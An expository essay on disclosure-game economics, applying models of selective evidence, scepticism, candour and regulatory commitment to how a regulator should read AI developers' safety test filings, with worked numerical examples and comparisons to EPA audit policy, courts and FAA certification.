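Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves a general version of this. As in Lipman's model, a filer's type covers everything it holds. Some types can imitate others by leaving things out: a filer with seven passes can imitate one with three, but not the reverse. Let *f* and *g* be the beliefs of two reviewers, and let type *t* be able to imitate type *t′*. The first reviewer expects more evidence than the second if, for every such pair,

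*f*(*t*) / *f*(*t′*) ≥ *g*(*t*) / *g*(*t′*).

In other words, the first reviewer always thinks the better-equipped type relatively more likely than the second does. Rappoport shows that if the two reviewers share a goal, whatever it is, the first will respond to every filing at least as unfavourably as the second. The converse also holds when both reviewers consider the same types possible, so a reviewer who is more sceptical in this general sense must expect more evidence. Disclosure games often have several equilibria, and the theorem concerns the one that is best for the reviewer.

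The definition requires more than expecting a larger pool on average. When the filer draws items at random and only the number of them is uncertain, every larger number must become more likely relative to every smaller one. If a reviewer raises the chance of a very large pool but lowers the chance of a medium one relative to a small one, the reviewer could judge some filings more favourably than before. The definition applies whether the additional evidence is good or bad. A reviewer becomes more sceptical even if the filer is likely to have gathered favourable results, because scepticism depends on how many filers could have sent the same filing after leaving something out.

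Rappoport connects the theorem to the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence. These jurors expect the prosecution to have more evidence, so they notice what it has not presented. He also mentions firms known for keeping detailed records. By the same reasoning, three passing results from a developer that can run thousands of automated tests overnight deserve less weight than three from a laboratory that needs a month for each test.

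However much evidence a filer holds, it never does worse when the reviewer thinks it holds less. A regulator should therefore be wary of a developer's own account of how few tests it was able to run.

### When the pool has no obvious limit

In the example, a filer with ten passes could prove it had no failures, because no pool was larger than ten. Without a maximum, each additional pass also suggests the filer ran more tests. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies people who pass evidence on to their successors, such as managers telling new staff about the rewards of hard work. Successors cannot tell how much evidence their predecessors had. Each good item they receive points to another stretch that may have contained hidden bad items. As communication becomes more reliable, these stretches grow longer, and in the limit people pass on only the most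 favourable kind of evidence.

Suppose that, before each pass-or-fail test, the filer continues with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops for good, so that it runs nine tests on average but might run any number. It reports only its passes. The chance that it gets another pass before it stops is 0.81/0.91 = 0.890 for a safe system and 0.45/0.55 = 0.818 for an unsafe one, so each additional pass has a ratio of only 1.09, instead of 1.8. The reviewer also learns that the filer stopped before it got another pass, which has a ratio of 0.110/0.182 = 0.60. Three passes therefore have a combined ratio of 1.09³ × 0.60, or about 0.78, while ten have a ratio of 1.4 and thirty have a ratio of 7.6. More passes still help the filer, but thirty prove little more than three did when the reviewer knew that there were only three tests.

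### Trimming a large data set

A filing with only passes looks suspicious, but a filer with a lot of data can avoid this by including some failures. Ying Gao's *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* models a filer with so many observations that the proportions in its full data set reveal the truth. The reviewer does not know how much data the filer has but can see how much it submits. The filer can drop observations until the remaining proportions match those of a better system, but each omission makes the submitted data set smaller.

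If an unsafe system has 1,000 results, about 500 passes and 500 failures, the filer can imitate a safe system's pass rate of 90 per cent by disclosing all 500 passes and only about 56 failures. The filing of 556 results looks exactly like the complete records of a safe system tested 556 times. The filer needs the 56 failures to match the safe system's pass rate, so including them is not a sign of honesty.

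The size of the filing now matters more than its pass rate. Suppose filers can have any number of results up to 1,000, with all numbers equally likely whether the system is safe or not, and every filer with an unsafe system trims its data in this way. A filing of more than 556 results with a 90 per cent pass rate can only come from a safe system, because an unsafe one would need more than 1,000 results to imitate it. Smaller filings can come from either, but filings from unsafe systems are spread evenly between 0 and 556, while those from safe systems are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. Unsafe systems are therefore 1.8 times as likely as safe ones to produce a filing of 360 passes and 40 failures (a safe-to-unsafe ratio of 0.56), even though the same filing would be overwhelming evidence of safety if taken at face value.

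Gao shows more generally that the reviewer can concentrate on the outcomes most characteristic of a better system, meaning those with the highest likelihood ratio. In this example, those outcomes are passes, and an unsafe system can never have more than 500 of them. A reviewer could distinguish a few possible states just as well without the rest of the data. Filers with good systems or little data do worse than under full disclosure, while those with bad systems and a lot of data do better. These differences shrink as the reviewer becomes more certain how much data the filer has, and vanish when the reviewer knows the exact amount.

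A duty to submit all data may not give the reviewer that certainty. Gao points out that even under mandatory disclosure, the filer largely decides which observations are admissible. A developer might exclude failed test runs, saying the software was misconfigured, and the reviewer would have to find out whether the developer also excluded passing runs for the same reason.

### Records that can be cut only at the start

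A filer has less room to pick favourable results when they come in a sequence it cannot break up. In Shaofei Jiang's hedge fund example, the manager can hide early trading but has to show every week from his chosen starting date onwards. An AI developer that submits a continuous log of weekly test results would be in a similar position.

Restricting the filer to its latest results makes a large pool of tests much less useful to it. An unsafe system with ten results has at least three passes 95 per cent of the time, but its latest three results are all passes only 12.5 per cent of the time, however many tests came earlier. This protection requires a fixed end date, because a filer that can choose when to submit can wait for three passes in a row.

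Jiang finds that in equilibrium the manager often starts the record early enough to include some bad results that he could have hidden. In his model, good and bad results have equal weight, so a record's face value depends on the number of good results minus the number of bad ones. Take a record that reads, from oldest to newest, bad, good, bad, good, good. The latest two results have a balance of two, and so do the latest four, which include a bad one. The manager shows at least the latest four. Managers with shorter histories can produce a record of two results but not four, so the reviewer would think less of him if he showed only two.

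A second reason applies to managers whose results are mostly bad. If all of them showed nothing, investors would think so poorly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more bad weeks than good would do better to show his results. Some of these managers therefore submit records that look worse than an empty one, and investors treat them no worse. Jiang assumes that managers tell the whole truth whenever they lose nothing by it, and that investors take unexpected records at face value.

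### What a large filing proves

A filing proves that the pool contains at least the results it shows, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often an unsafe system's pool would contain as much. In the example with three or ten tests, 95 per cent of unsafe systems with ten results have at least three passes, but only 5 per cent have at least eight. A filing with eight passes and two failures is worth 4.41, while one with three passes and no failures is worth 0.79, so a regulator that prefers the filing without failures is choosing the weaker evidence.

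If the reviewer can put an upper limit on the pool, it can also calculate the worst that a filing could be hiding. Let *M* be the largest number of tests that the filer could have run and *k* the number of passes it shows. Even if all the other results exist and are failures, the likelihood ratio is at least

1.8^*k* × 0.2^(*M* − *k*).

With a limit of ten tests, the filer must show at least eight passes for the ratio to be above 1. With a limit of 100, the filer must show at least 74. In general, passes must make up a little over 73 per cent of the largest possible pool before they favour safety whatever the filer has left out. This calculation needs only a limit on the number of tests, not an estimate of how filers behave or how large their pools usually are. A regulator might get that limit from the cost of each test, the computing time available or a register in which filers enter tests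 before running them.

A filer that ran only three tests gains nothing from this method unless the limit is close to three. It can run more tests and show all the results, or it can let someone else confirm how many it ran. If an outside laboratory certifies that it ran only three, the same three passes are worth 5.83 again.

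## Should an unfavourable result count for less because the filer showed it?

In the simplest models, nobody discloses a result that hurts their case. Hart and colleagues extend their salary example to a professor who holds two letters, one accepting a paper of his and one rejecting another. He is worth 42, but if he shows only the acceptance, the dean can't tell him from professors who have only good news, and pays all of them 90. They note that few job applicants enclose their rejection letters, but safety filings contain many failed tests and known faults. A reviewer who finds one has to decide how much weight to give it as evidence about the hazard, and whether a filer that discloses a failure deserves more trust about everything else.

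### Why a filer shows a result that hurts it

Often the filer has little choice about showing an unfavourable result. If a rule requires the test, or an outside laboratory ran it, omitting the result would count against the filer almost as heavily as the failure itself, so the filer loses little by showing it. The reviewer then learns nothing about whether the filer would have shown a failure that nobody else knew about.

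A filer may also show an unfavourable result because it expects the result to come out later. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), a study of environmental self-audits, notes that an employee may turn whistleblower, a court may make staff testify, or someone may leak the audit files to the regulator. A filer that admits a failure for this reason will probably admit others that are just as hard to hide, but it may still withhold a result that only two people have seen.

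A filer may also show a bad result because silence would be worse for it. In the earlier model, with a 90 per cent chance that the filer holds a result, silence is worth 0.24, so a filer with a score of 0.3 shows it even though the average score is 0.5. Jiang's fund managers disclose losing weeks for a similar reason, though none of them is honest by nature. Showing the bad result was their best move, so it gives no reason to expect openness when silence would hurt them less.

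Some filers dislike deceiving people and show whatever they have. Others don't mind deceiving people but want to appear honest. An advertisement for dBase IV admitted that the software cost more and handled errors worse than competing products, presumably to make the advertisement's other claims more believable.

An unfavourable result in a filing gives the reviewer good reason to trust the rest only if the filer discloses everything on principle. The reviewer usually can't tell why the filer disclosed it.

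### What the result proves and what the admission proves

When a filer discloses a failed test, the reviewer should give it the same weight as evidence about the hazard as if they had run the test themselves. The decision to disclose it is also evidence about the filer, and so about how complete the rest of the filing is.

Suppose a developer tests its system in two hazard areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A safe system again passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. The developer has run either two or three tests in each area, with equal chance. The system may be safe in one area and unsafe in the other. The developer is equally likely to be open, showing every result in both areas, or selective, showing only the passes in both.

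The reviewer sees two passes in the first area and nothing else. Either the filer ran two tests and passed both, or it ran three, failed one and is selective. The probabilities are:

- If the system is safe there, 1/2 × 0.9² + 1/2 × 1/2 × (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) = 0.466.
- If it is unsafe there, 1/2 × 0.5² + 1/2 × 1/2 × (3 × 0.5³) = 0.219.

A filing that shows only two passes has a likelihood ratio of 0.466/0.219 = 2.13. If it also shows a failure, only an open filer with three tests could have sent it, and the ratio is (3 × 0.9² × 0.1)/(3 × 0.5³) = 0.65. This is the product of the separate ratios for two passes and a failure, 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2, so the failure counts in full.

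The admission also proves that the filer is open, so two passes in the second area must be the complete results there, and their ratio rises from 2.13 to 0.9²/0.5² = 3.24. If the filer shows only passes in the first area, the ratio falls slightly. For a reviewer who started at even odds that the system was safe in the first area, seeing two passes and no failures there raises the chance that the filer is selective from 50 to 61 per cent, which lowers the ratio for two passes in the second area to 2.00.

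| Results shown in the first area | Ratio for the first area | Ratio for two passes in the second area |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| Two passes and a failure | 0.65 | 3.24 |

A failure should count just as heavily when the filer discloses it, because the admission makes other results more credible but doesn't change how badly the system did on the test. If a reviewer was impressed by the filer's honesty and counted the failure as 0.5 instead of 0.2, the ratio for the first area would be 1.62. Starting from even odds, the reviewer would then put the probability that the system is safe there at 62 per cent, when it should be 39 per cent.

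A reviewer should not assume from one admitted failure that there are many more, because the filer may have disclosed everything. But if the filer chose which failures to admit, it probably chose the mildest, and the reviewer should worry about worse ones.

### When selective filers copy admissions

These figures assume that selective filers never admit a failure, and a second hazard area gives them no reason to do so. Suppose a selective filer has two passes and a failure in the first area and two passes in the second. A reviewer who started at even odds for each area would put the chance that the system is safe in both at 45 per cent if the filer hides the failure, and at 30 per cent if it admits it.

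But a filer that admits a failure gets credit for candour in every other area of the filing. In an example with five areas, the filer has a failure in one and two passes in each of the other four. The reviewer puts the chance that all five are safe at 11 per cent if the filer hides the failure and 13 per cent if the filer admits it, so a selective filer would rather admit it. Once selective filers do so, an admission no longer proves that the filer is open, and the reviewer has to give less credit for it.

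Trivial admissions are even easier to copy. If every developer has a minor fault with no bearing on safety, such as a mislabelled log, open filers will report it. If no selective filers did, reporting it would raise the value of two passes in a hazard area to 3.24, while leaving it out would reveal a filer as selective and lower the value of its two passes to 1.68. If half of selective filers report the fault, the 3.24 falls to 2.38. Since reporting it does them no harm, all of them will, and the value returns to 2.13, the same as if nobody had mentioned the log. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) describes a similar finding from earlier work on experts' reputations, that an agent who knows others can see its actions will imitate what they expect of a good agent.

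### Dziuda's model of two-sided arguments

*Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) models how much unfavourable evidence a selective filer should disclose. The filer holds a number of arguments, each for or against approval, and the reviewer doesn't know how many. An honest filer shows them all, but a biased filer wants approval whatever the merits. Quality is the share of all the arguments that favour approval. The reviewer approves if its estimate of quality meets a standard the filer doesn't know, so the biased filer tries to make that estimate as high as possible.

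In equilibrium, biased filers can't always leave out every opposing argument. If they did, only honest filers would submit reports with one or two opposing arguments, so the reviewer would take those reports at face value and rate the case as nearly perfect. Biased filers would then include one or two as well. The reviewer's estimate also can't keep rising with each admission. If it did, the only filers to admit nothing would be those with nothing to admit, and the reviewer would rate their reports as perfect, higher than any report with an admission. The estimate must therefore be the same over a range of admissions.

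Dziuda's 2006 working version shows how to find that range in the equilibria where the reviewer's estimate changes smoothly with the report. A biased filer with *R* favourable arguments shows all of them and at most *λ* opposing ones. The reviewer's estimate is *R*/(*R* + *λ*) for every report with *R* favourable arguments and *λ* or fewer opposing ones. This estimate must equal the average quality of the filers who send such reports. They include every biased filer with *R* favourable arguments, however many opposing ones it holds, but only those honest filers with *R* favourable arguments who hold *λ* or fewer opposing ones.

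In one example, each filer has 50 favourable arguments and between 0 and 50 opposing ones, with every number equally likely. If half of filers are biased, solving the equation gives a *λ* of about 18 and an estimate of 50/68, or 74 per cent. The table shows how these figures change with the share of biased filers.

| Share of filers who are biased | Most opposing arguments a biased filer shows | Reviewer's estimate of quality |
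|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 83% |
| 50% | 18 | 74% |
| 90% | 21 | 70% |

In the middle row, a report with 50 favourable arguments gets 74 per cent whether it contains no opposing ones, 5 or 18. Dziuda concludes that the opposing arguments a biased filer reveals do not influence the reviewer. This is compatible with the rule that a shown failure counts in full, because each admission has two opposite effects on the reviewer's estimate. An extra opposing argument means that quality is lower if the filer is honest, but that less is hidden if the filer is biased, because in equilibrium the biased filers with the most to hide admit the least. The strategies adjust until the two effects cancel out.

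A filer that admits more than 18 opposing arguments proves its honesty, and the reviewer believes the whole report. But the estimate is then at most 74 per cent, and it falls with each further admission. A filer can therefore prove its honesty only by accepting an estimate no better than the one a biased filer gets. If a developer's admissions make its case look stronger than a clean filing would, a reviewer should suspect that selective filers are making the same admissions to gain that advantage.

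The table also shows that biased filers can admit less and gain more in industries with a good reputation. When only one filer in ten is biased, a biased filer with 50 opposing arguments has a true quality of 50 per cent but gets an estimate of 83. The reviewer is still better off overall, because it meets honest filers more often.

The exact cancellation depends on every reader being sophisticated. Dziuda points out that if a small fraction of readers took reports at face value, a sophisticated reader would find two-sided reports more credible than one-sided ones. Biased filers would favour one-sided reports to impress the naive readers, so a larger share of the two-sided reports would come from honest filers. A developer whose filing also goes to customers and the press may have the same incentive, in which case an admission to the regulator deserves some credit.

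### Minor admissions and major omissions

Dziuda's model assumes that all arguments are equally important, so it leaves out the possibility that a filer admits a minor problem to help hide a serious one. A real developer could do this by volunteering that its AI model invents citations while withholding a test in which the model helped to plan a biological attack.

Environmental regulation offers some evidence on how often disclosed problems are minor. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for firms that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed under this Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999 with those EPA found through standard enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations and 17 per cent of the others. Before any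 reduction for disclosure, the average fine was $5,674 per disclosed violation and $17,800 per violation in EPA's standard administrative cases. An EPA newsletter promoting the policy highlighted 600 violations, of which 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that some firms may have disclosed many small violations as a "red herring", to satisfy regulators and make them look less hard for large ones. They present this as speculation, and their data can't show whether any firm that disclosed a paperwork violation was hiding an illegal emission.

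They also give explanations that involve no deceit. EPA waived the punitive part of a fine but still charged firms for what they had saved by breaking the rule. Let *F* be the total fine, *x* the punitive share and *p* the chance that EPA would find the violation by itself. A firm that discloses pays *F*(1 − *x*), and one that stays silent expects to pay *pF*, so disclosure is cheaper when

*x* > 1 − *p*.

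In GTE's case the punitive share was 98 per cent, so disclosure was worthwhile if EPA had more than about a 2 per cent chance of finding the violations. A firm that saved a lot of money by not replacing its pollution controls might face a fine that was only half punitive, and would disclose only if the chance of discovery was above 50 per cent. Paperwork violations may also be cheaper to find, and disclosing an emission is more likely to expose a firm to private lawsuits. Any of these explanations would lead firms to disclose mostly paperwork violations, so a long list of them is weak evidence about a firm's emissions.

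One proposed experiment would distinguish the red herring explanation from the others. The EPA could announce in some areas that disclosing a violation would not affect a firm's chance of inspection. If disclosures of minor violations then fell sharply in those areas, firms had probably been using them to reduce scrutiny.

The pattern was still visible in 2008, when EPA acknowledged, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, that many of the violations reported so far had been minor paperwork problems, although some serious cases had led to multimillion-dollar fines. EPA still runs the policy and now takes most civil disclosures through an online portal.

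### How to tell a costly admission from a cheap one

A reviewer can start by asking how much the admission hurt the filer. In the example with two hazard areas, admitting the failure cut the ratio for its own area by a factor of 3.3 and raised the ratio for the other by a factor of 1.6, a trade that a selective filer would not make. Admitting the mislabelled log did the filer no harm, so any filer could report it. The number of admissions is a poor guide, since admitting to 511 unreported batteries may harm a firm less than admitting to one illegal discharge.

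The reviewer should judge how much an admission hurts the filer by how far it weakens the claim on which approval depends. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, a failed biology test threatens that claim, whereas an admission about invented citations may embarrass the developer but leaves the claim intact. The reviewer should also consider whether it would have learned of the result anyway, because a filer loses very little by admitting something that an outside laboratory was about to send the reviewer.

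Filers often explain the failures they report, and they have good reason to. PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* summarizes a meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe, who found that messages that raise opposing points are more persuasive than one-sided messages if they also rebut those points, and can be less persuasive if they don't. A reviewer should therefore judge the explanation separately from the result. For example, a log showing that a test server crashed is hard evidence, but the filer's claim that the failure was "not representative" is only an assertion.

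Even a damaging admission makes another part of the filing more credible only if the filer used the same disclosure policy for both. The rise from 2.13 to 3.24 assumed a single policy for cyberattacks and biology. If separate teams decide what to submit in each area, openness in one is weak evidence of openness in the other, and the ratio stays close to 2.13.

### When candour deserves credit

The best empirical case for rewarding candour also comes from environmental regulation. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that voluntarily disclosed violations, which is the benefit Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected some firms of seeking. But the firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter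 treatment seemed justified. Minor disclosures can evidently come from firms that are fixing their problems.

The average covered facilities with very different results. In an earlier working version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of the improvement among facilities with clean compliance records and no evidence of it among those with a more troubled history. A regulator who relaxed scrutiny of every firm that disclosed something would have been wrong about the second group, where a hidden violation also seems most likely.

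There is also a practical argument for giving some credit. In the example, an open filer that admits its failure falls from 2.13 to 0.65 in the area where it failed. If the reviewer never trusts it more in other areas, openness only hurts the filer, and filers that started out open may learn to be selective. A regulator can also promise leniency in advance, but that raises separate problems. The argument is strongest when a filer whose earlier disclosures have proved complete volunteers a result that damages its main claim.

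If an admission did the filer little harm or was unavoidable, the reviewer should count the result but give no credit for candour. The reviewer should be especially reluctant to inspect less in return. A filer with a serious result to hide values lighter inspection more than an honest filer does, so this reward would especially attract filers who are hiding something.

A reviewer who already holds some evidence can use it to test a filer's candour. Dziuda conjectures that a reader who knows some opposing arguments will expect an honest filer to include them, and will suspect bias if they are missing. Suppose an outside researcher tells a regulator, without the developer's knowledge, that the developer's system failed a particular test. If the filing omits the failure, the regulator knows that the filer is selective, and two passes in another hazard area are worth only 1.68. If the filing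 includes the failure, and it is damaging enough that a selective filer would have hidden it, the two passes are worth 3.24.

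## Should a regulator announce in advance how it will treat missing evidence?

So far the regulator has read each filing and then drawn whatever conclusion the evidence supported. It could instead publish a rule in advance, such as refusing any application with a gap. This rule may only describe how the regulator already intends to read filings, or it may commit the regulator to a decision it would rather not take once the filing arrives. Telling filers what to expect is often useful, but in many disclosure games the regulator gains nothing by binding itself.

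### Promises in the salary example

In the salary example of Hart and colleagues, half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth 90. If the dean makes no promise in advance, the professors worth 30 hide their evidence, and he pays every silent professor 50, the average worth of that group. Suppose he wants salaries to match true worth and judges his success by the average squared error. He pays the professors worth 90 correctly, so the average squared error is 0.25 × 20² + 0.5 × 10² = 150.

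Now suppose the dean commits in advance to one salary for professors who disclose bad evidence and another for those who stay silent. Ideally he would pay 30 for disclosure and 60 for silence, but then professors with bad evidence would stay silent. To get them to disclose it, he has to pay them at least as much as he pays for silence, even though they are worth half as much as professors with no evidence.

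| The dean's policy | Pay for admitted bad evidence | Pay for silence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 30 (nobody admits it) | 50 | 150 |
| Reward admissions | 55 | 50 | 206 |
| Ignore silence | 60 | 60 | 225 |
| Assume the worst | 30 | 30 | 450 |

If the dean pays the same salary *x* for silence and for bad evidence, the error is 150 + 0.75(*x* − 50)², which is smallest at *x* = 50. If he promises to assume the worst and pay 30 for silence, he gets the most information because nobody gains by hiding anything. But this policy also produces the largest error, because he has to keep his promise and pay that salary to the professors without evidence, who outnumber those with bad evidence by two to one.

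### Why the promise adds nothing

Hart and colleagues prove that this holds for a whole class of situations, which they call evidence games. Without any commitment, the reviewer does as well as it could under the best schedule of rewards it might have announced. (Experimenters have since tested the prediction in the laboratory.)

Suppose that in equilibrium filer A omits evidence to look like filer B. A must be worth less than B, since nobody gains by passing for someone worth less. A has all of B's evidence and more, so it can always file what B would file. The reviewer can therefore get A to show everything only by rewarding it at least as well as B. If the reviewer rewards A more than B, either A gets more than it is worth or B gets less than it is worth, and narrowing the difference brings at least one of them closer to the right reward. The reviewer therefore does best by rewarding them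 equally, which already happens when A hides its evidence. A promise can thus separate a filer with more evidence from one with less only if the extra evidence is good news, which a filer would show without a promise.

The proof needs four conditions, and Hart and colleagues give counterexamples to show that it fails without any of them:

- Every filer wants the highest reward it can get, whatever it knows.
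- A filer can show everything it holds. And if A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C.
- The reviewer chooses from a continuous scale. Whatever it believes, one reward is best, and rewards get steadily worse on either side of it.
- Filers have a slight preference for telling the whole truth.

Under the last condition, which Hart and colleagues call truth-leaning, a filer shows everything if withholding evidence would earn it the same reward. Any filer also has a tiny chance of showing everything regardless of the reward, perhaps by attaching a document by mistake, so the reviewer takes an unexpected filing at face value.

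This preference rules out some bad equilibria. In the version of the salary example with letters, 20 per cent of professors have only an acceptance and are worth 102, while 5 per cent have an acceptance and a rejection and are worth 42. In one equilibrium, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. He would ignore an acceptance letter because he assumes that anyone who showed one would be hiding a rejection. His average squared error is 594, compared with 294 in the equilibrium where professors show their acceptances. If he instead believed that a professor who unexpectedly showed an acceptance had no rejection, he would pay that professor 102. Professors with only an acceptance would then show it, and the bad equilibrium would no longer hold.

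An announcement can have the same effect without binding anyone. If the dean says he will take acceptance letters seriously, professors send them. He then finds that those who send them are worth 90 on average, so he wants to pay them that. A regulator that can only approve or refuse can use the same method when the average filer meets its standard. Without an announcement, every filer may stay silent and win approval, as an earlier example showed. If the regulator announces that it will refuse silent filers, those that meet the standard will prove that they do. Only substandard filers then stay silent, so the regulator wants to refuse them.

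### Silence in court

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects a defendant's right to remain silent, and under the prevailing interpretation a judge or jury may not draw an adverse inference from that silence. Hart and colleagues see this rule as a commitment to ignore silence. In equilibrium, readers draw inferences from silence, and the best rule they could commit to gives the same result. Hart and colleagues therefore conclude that courts should allow adverse inferences and certainly should not commit to ruling them out. They prefer the approach of an English Act of 1994, which gives telling the whole truth a small advantage over telling part of it by warning suspects that staying silent about something they later rely on in court may harm their defence.

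One objection is that juries may read too much into silence. In the salary example, a dean who ignores silence pays 60, which is 10 too much. A dean who reads too much into silence makes a larger error only if he pays less than 40. A ban on adverse inference therefore helps if people would otherwise read far too much into silence, but the experiments mentioned earlier suggest that they more often read too little into it.

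People also stay silent for reasons other than guilt. A suspect may be protecting a relative or following a lawyer's advice. A developer may withhold a biology test because publishing the details would help an attacker. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, silence had a likelihood ratio of 0.41 when there was a 90 per cent chance that the filer had run the test. If one filer in five would withhold any result for unrelated reasons, the ratio rises to 0.62, so the regulator should still draw an inference from silence, but a weaker one.

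The strongest objection is that a court may consider it much worse to punish an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The theorem allows for this, because the reviewer can care more about errors for some types than for others. If the dean counts errors about professors with no evidence three times as heavily, he pays silent professors about 56, which is still less than 60. Another version is that a right to silence gives guilty suspects a safer option than inventing a story, which makes innocent suspects' stories easier to believe. That argument is about statements that nobody can check, and it is weaker for test records that a filer can withhold but not forge.

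A company applying for approval also has a weaker claim to protection than a defendant, because it is asking for permission to do something hazardous and can withdraw its application. But a regulator, like a criminal court, often has to choose between two verdicts, and in those cases the theorem's condition about a continuous scale fails.

### Approving or refusing an aircraft

*Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) includes an example in which a manufacturer asks the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new aircraft. Jiang notes that Boeing failed to tell the FAA about a design change to MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX.

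In the example, the design is good or bad with equal probability. If it is bad, there is a 2/3 chance that the manufacturer has bad evidence, such as a mechanical failure in a test flight. Otherwise the manufacturer has no evidence. The manufacturer can show or withhold bad evidence. It gains 1 if the FAA approves the design and nothing if the FAA refuses. The FAA gains 1 by approving a good design, loses 2 by approving a bad one, and gets 0 if it refuses. It therefore wants to approve only if the design has more than a 2/3 chance of being good.

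Let *p* be the share of manufacturers with bad evidence who withhold it. Clean filings come from the half of manufacturers with good designs, from the sixth whose bad designs produced no evidence, and from a share *p* of the third who have bad evidence. The chance that a design with a clean filing is good is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6 + *p*/3) = 3/(4 + 2*p*).

If nobody withheld evidence, this chance would be 3/4 and the FAA would approve every clean filing. Every manufacturer with bad evidence would then want to withhold it. That would lower the chance to 1/2, and the FAA would refuse clean filings. In equilibrium, at least a quarter of the manufacturers with bad evidence withhold it, and the FAA refuses everyone, including the half with good designs.

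Assuming that manufacturers slightly prefer to tell the truth doesn't resolve this. When the FAA refuses everyone, a truth-leaning manufacturer would show bad evidence because it loses nothing by doing so. But if they all did, clean filings would be good enough to approve, and manufacturers would again gain by hiding bad evidence. Jiang concludes that the game has no truth-leaning equilibrium. If the FAA instead gave each design a score from 0 to 1, every manufacturer with bad evidence would hide it, and the FAA would score every clean filing 0.5.

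Suppose the FAA now binds itself to approve clean filings with probability *q* and filings that admit bad evidence with probability *a*. Manufacturers will admit bad evidence only if *a* is at least *q*. The FAA's average gain is then

*q*(1/2 × 1 − 1/6 × 2) − *a*(1/3 × 2) = *q*/6 − 2*a*/3.

Even when *a* is as low as *q*, the FAA gets −*q*/2. If *a* is lower than *q*, manufacturers hide their bad evidence and the FAA again gets −*q*/2. It therefore does best with *q* = 0, which means refusing everyone, as it did without a promise. The rule that gets manufacturers to disclose failures also requires the FAA to approve aircraft that it then knows are bad.

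In lecture slides on mechanism design, Lipman gives a more general result from his work with Ben-Porath and Dekel, which is that committing to a rule in advance has no value in any problem where the reviewer can only accept or reject. A filer that wants approval responds to any rule by maximizing its chance of approval. It may have several ways to do that, but they all lead to the same verdicts, so the reviewer is indifferent between them. If it were not, it might need to commit to a rule to steer filers towards the response it prefers.

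### Adding a penalty for omissions

Suppose instead that the regulator discovers a withheld result with probability *d*, and then imposes a fine *F*, measured on the same scale as the value of approval. A manufacturer with bad evidence gets 0 by showing it. By withholding it, the manufacturer gets at most

1 − *dF*.

If *dF* is greater than 1, showing the evidence is better even if the FAA approves every clean filing. All the bad evidence then comes out, a clean filing has a 3/4 chance of describing a good design, and the FAA approves it. Its average gain over all applications is

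1/2 × 1 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

| | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Regulator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, with or without a promise | None | None | 0 |
| Expected fine above the value of approval | All | One in three | 1/6 |
| Regulator knows the quality of every design | All | None | 1/2 |

The fine works because it depends on something other than the filing. A manufacturer that withholds bad evidence sends the same clean filing as one that has none, so any verdict the regulator promises for clean filings applies to both. But the fine falls only on manufacturers that have bad evidence to hide. Honest manufacturers gain the most, since their good designs now win approval.

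Even so, a quarter of the approved designs are bad, because a third of bad designs never produced any bad evidence. The fine can get applicants to disclose the results they have, but it can't improve the tests. The gain of 1/6 doesn't include the cost of looking for omissions, so the regulator should spend no more than 1/6 per application on looking for them.

The fine has to be large when omissions are hard to find. If the regulator discovers one in ten, the fine must be more than ten times the value of approval. If the manufacturer also loses its approval when it is caught, withholding yields (1 − *d*) − *dF*, and the fine need only be more than nine times that value. A manufacturer that can't pay such a fine won't be deterred by it, so a regulator may do better to raise the chance of discovery. If the regulator discovers half of all omissions, the fine need only be more than twice the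 value of approval, or more than the value itself if the manufacturer also loses its approval.

With smaller fines, it again matters whether the FAA can commit in advance. Suppose *dF* is 0.5 and the company pays a fine for an omission whether or not it wins approval. Without a commitment, the FAA approves half of clean filings, a quarter of manufacturers with bad evidence withhold it, and the FAA's average gain is still 0. (Jiang finds the same pattern when manufacturers get a small reward for telling the truth.) If the FAA could bind itself to approve slightly under half of clean filings, manufacturers would do better to disclose all their bad evidence, and the FAA's average gain would rise to about 0.5 × 1/6 = 1/12. The promise would have to be binding, because once every manufacturer was disclosing, the FAA would want to approve all clean filings. A more practical version is to let every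 manufacturer with a clean filing sell just under half as many aircraft, which has the same effect if the gains and losses on both sides shrink in proportion.

The regulator also needs to commit to looking for omissions. If the fine works, everyone discloses, inspectors find nothing, and the regulator could save money by ending inspections. Filers who expected that would start to withhold evidence again. A law or a protected budget that keeps the inspections going can therefore be more useful than any promise about verdicts.

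### Filers who want different things

Binding promises about verdicts can help when filers want different things. Hart and colleagues change their salary example so that half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have evidence that they are worth 30. The professors with bad evidence now want a salary as close as possible to 50, rather than as high as possible, because a salary above 50 would bring duties they dislike.

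If the dean can't commit to salaries in advance, professors with bad evidence hide it and he pays everyone 45, an error of 15 each time. If he commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, these professors show their evidence, because 30 is closer to the 50 they want. He then pays them correctly and overpays only the others, by 15. He does even better if he pays 70 for silence. But he needs commitment, because once the bad evidence is disclosed, he knows that every silent professor is worth 60 and would like to pay them 60. If professors with bad evidence expected him to do that, they would hide it.

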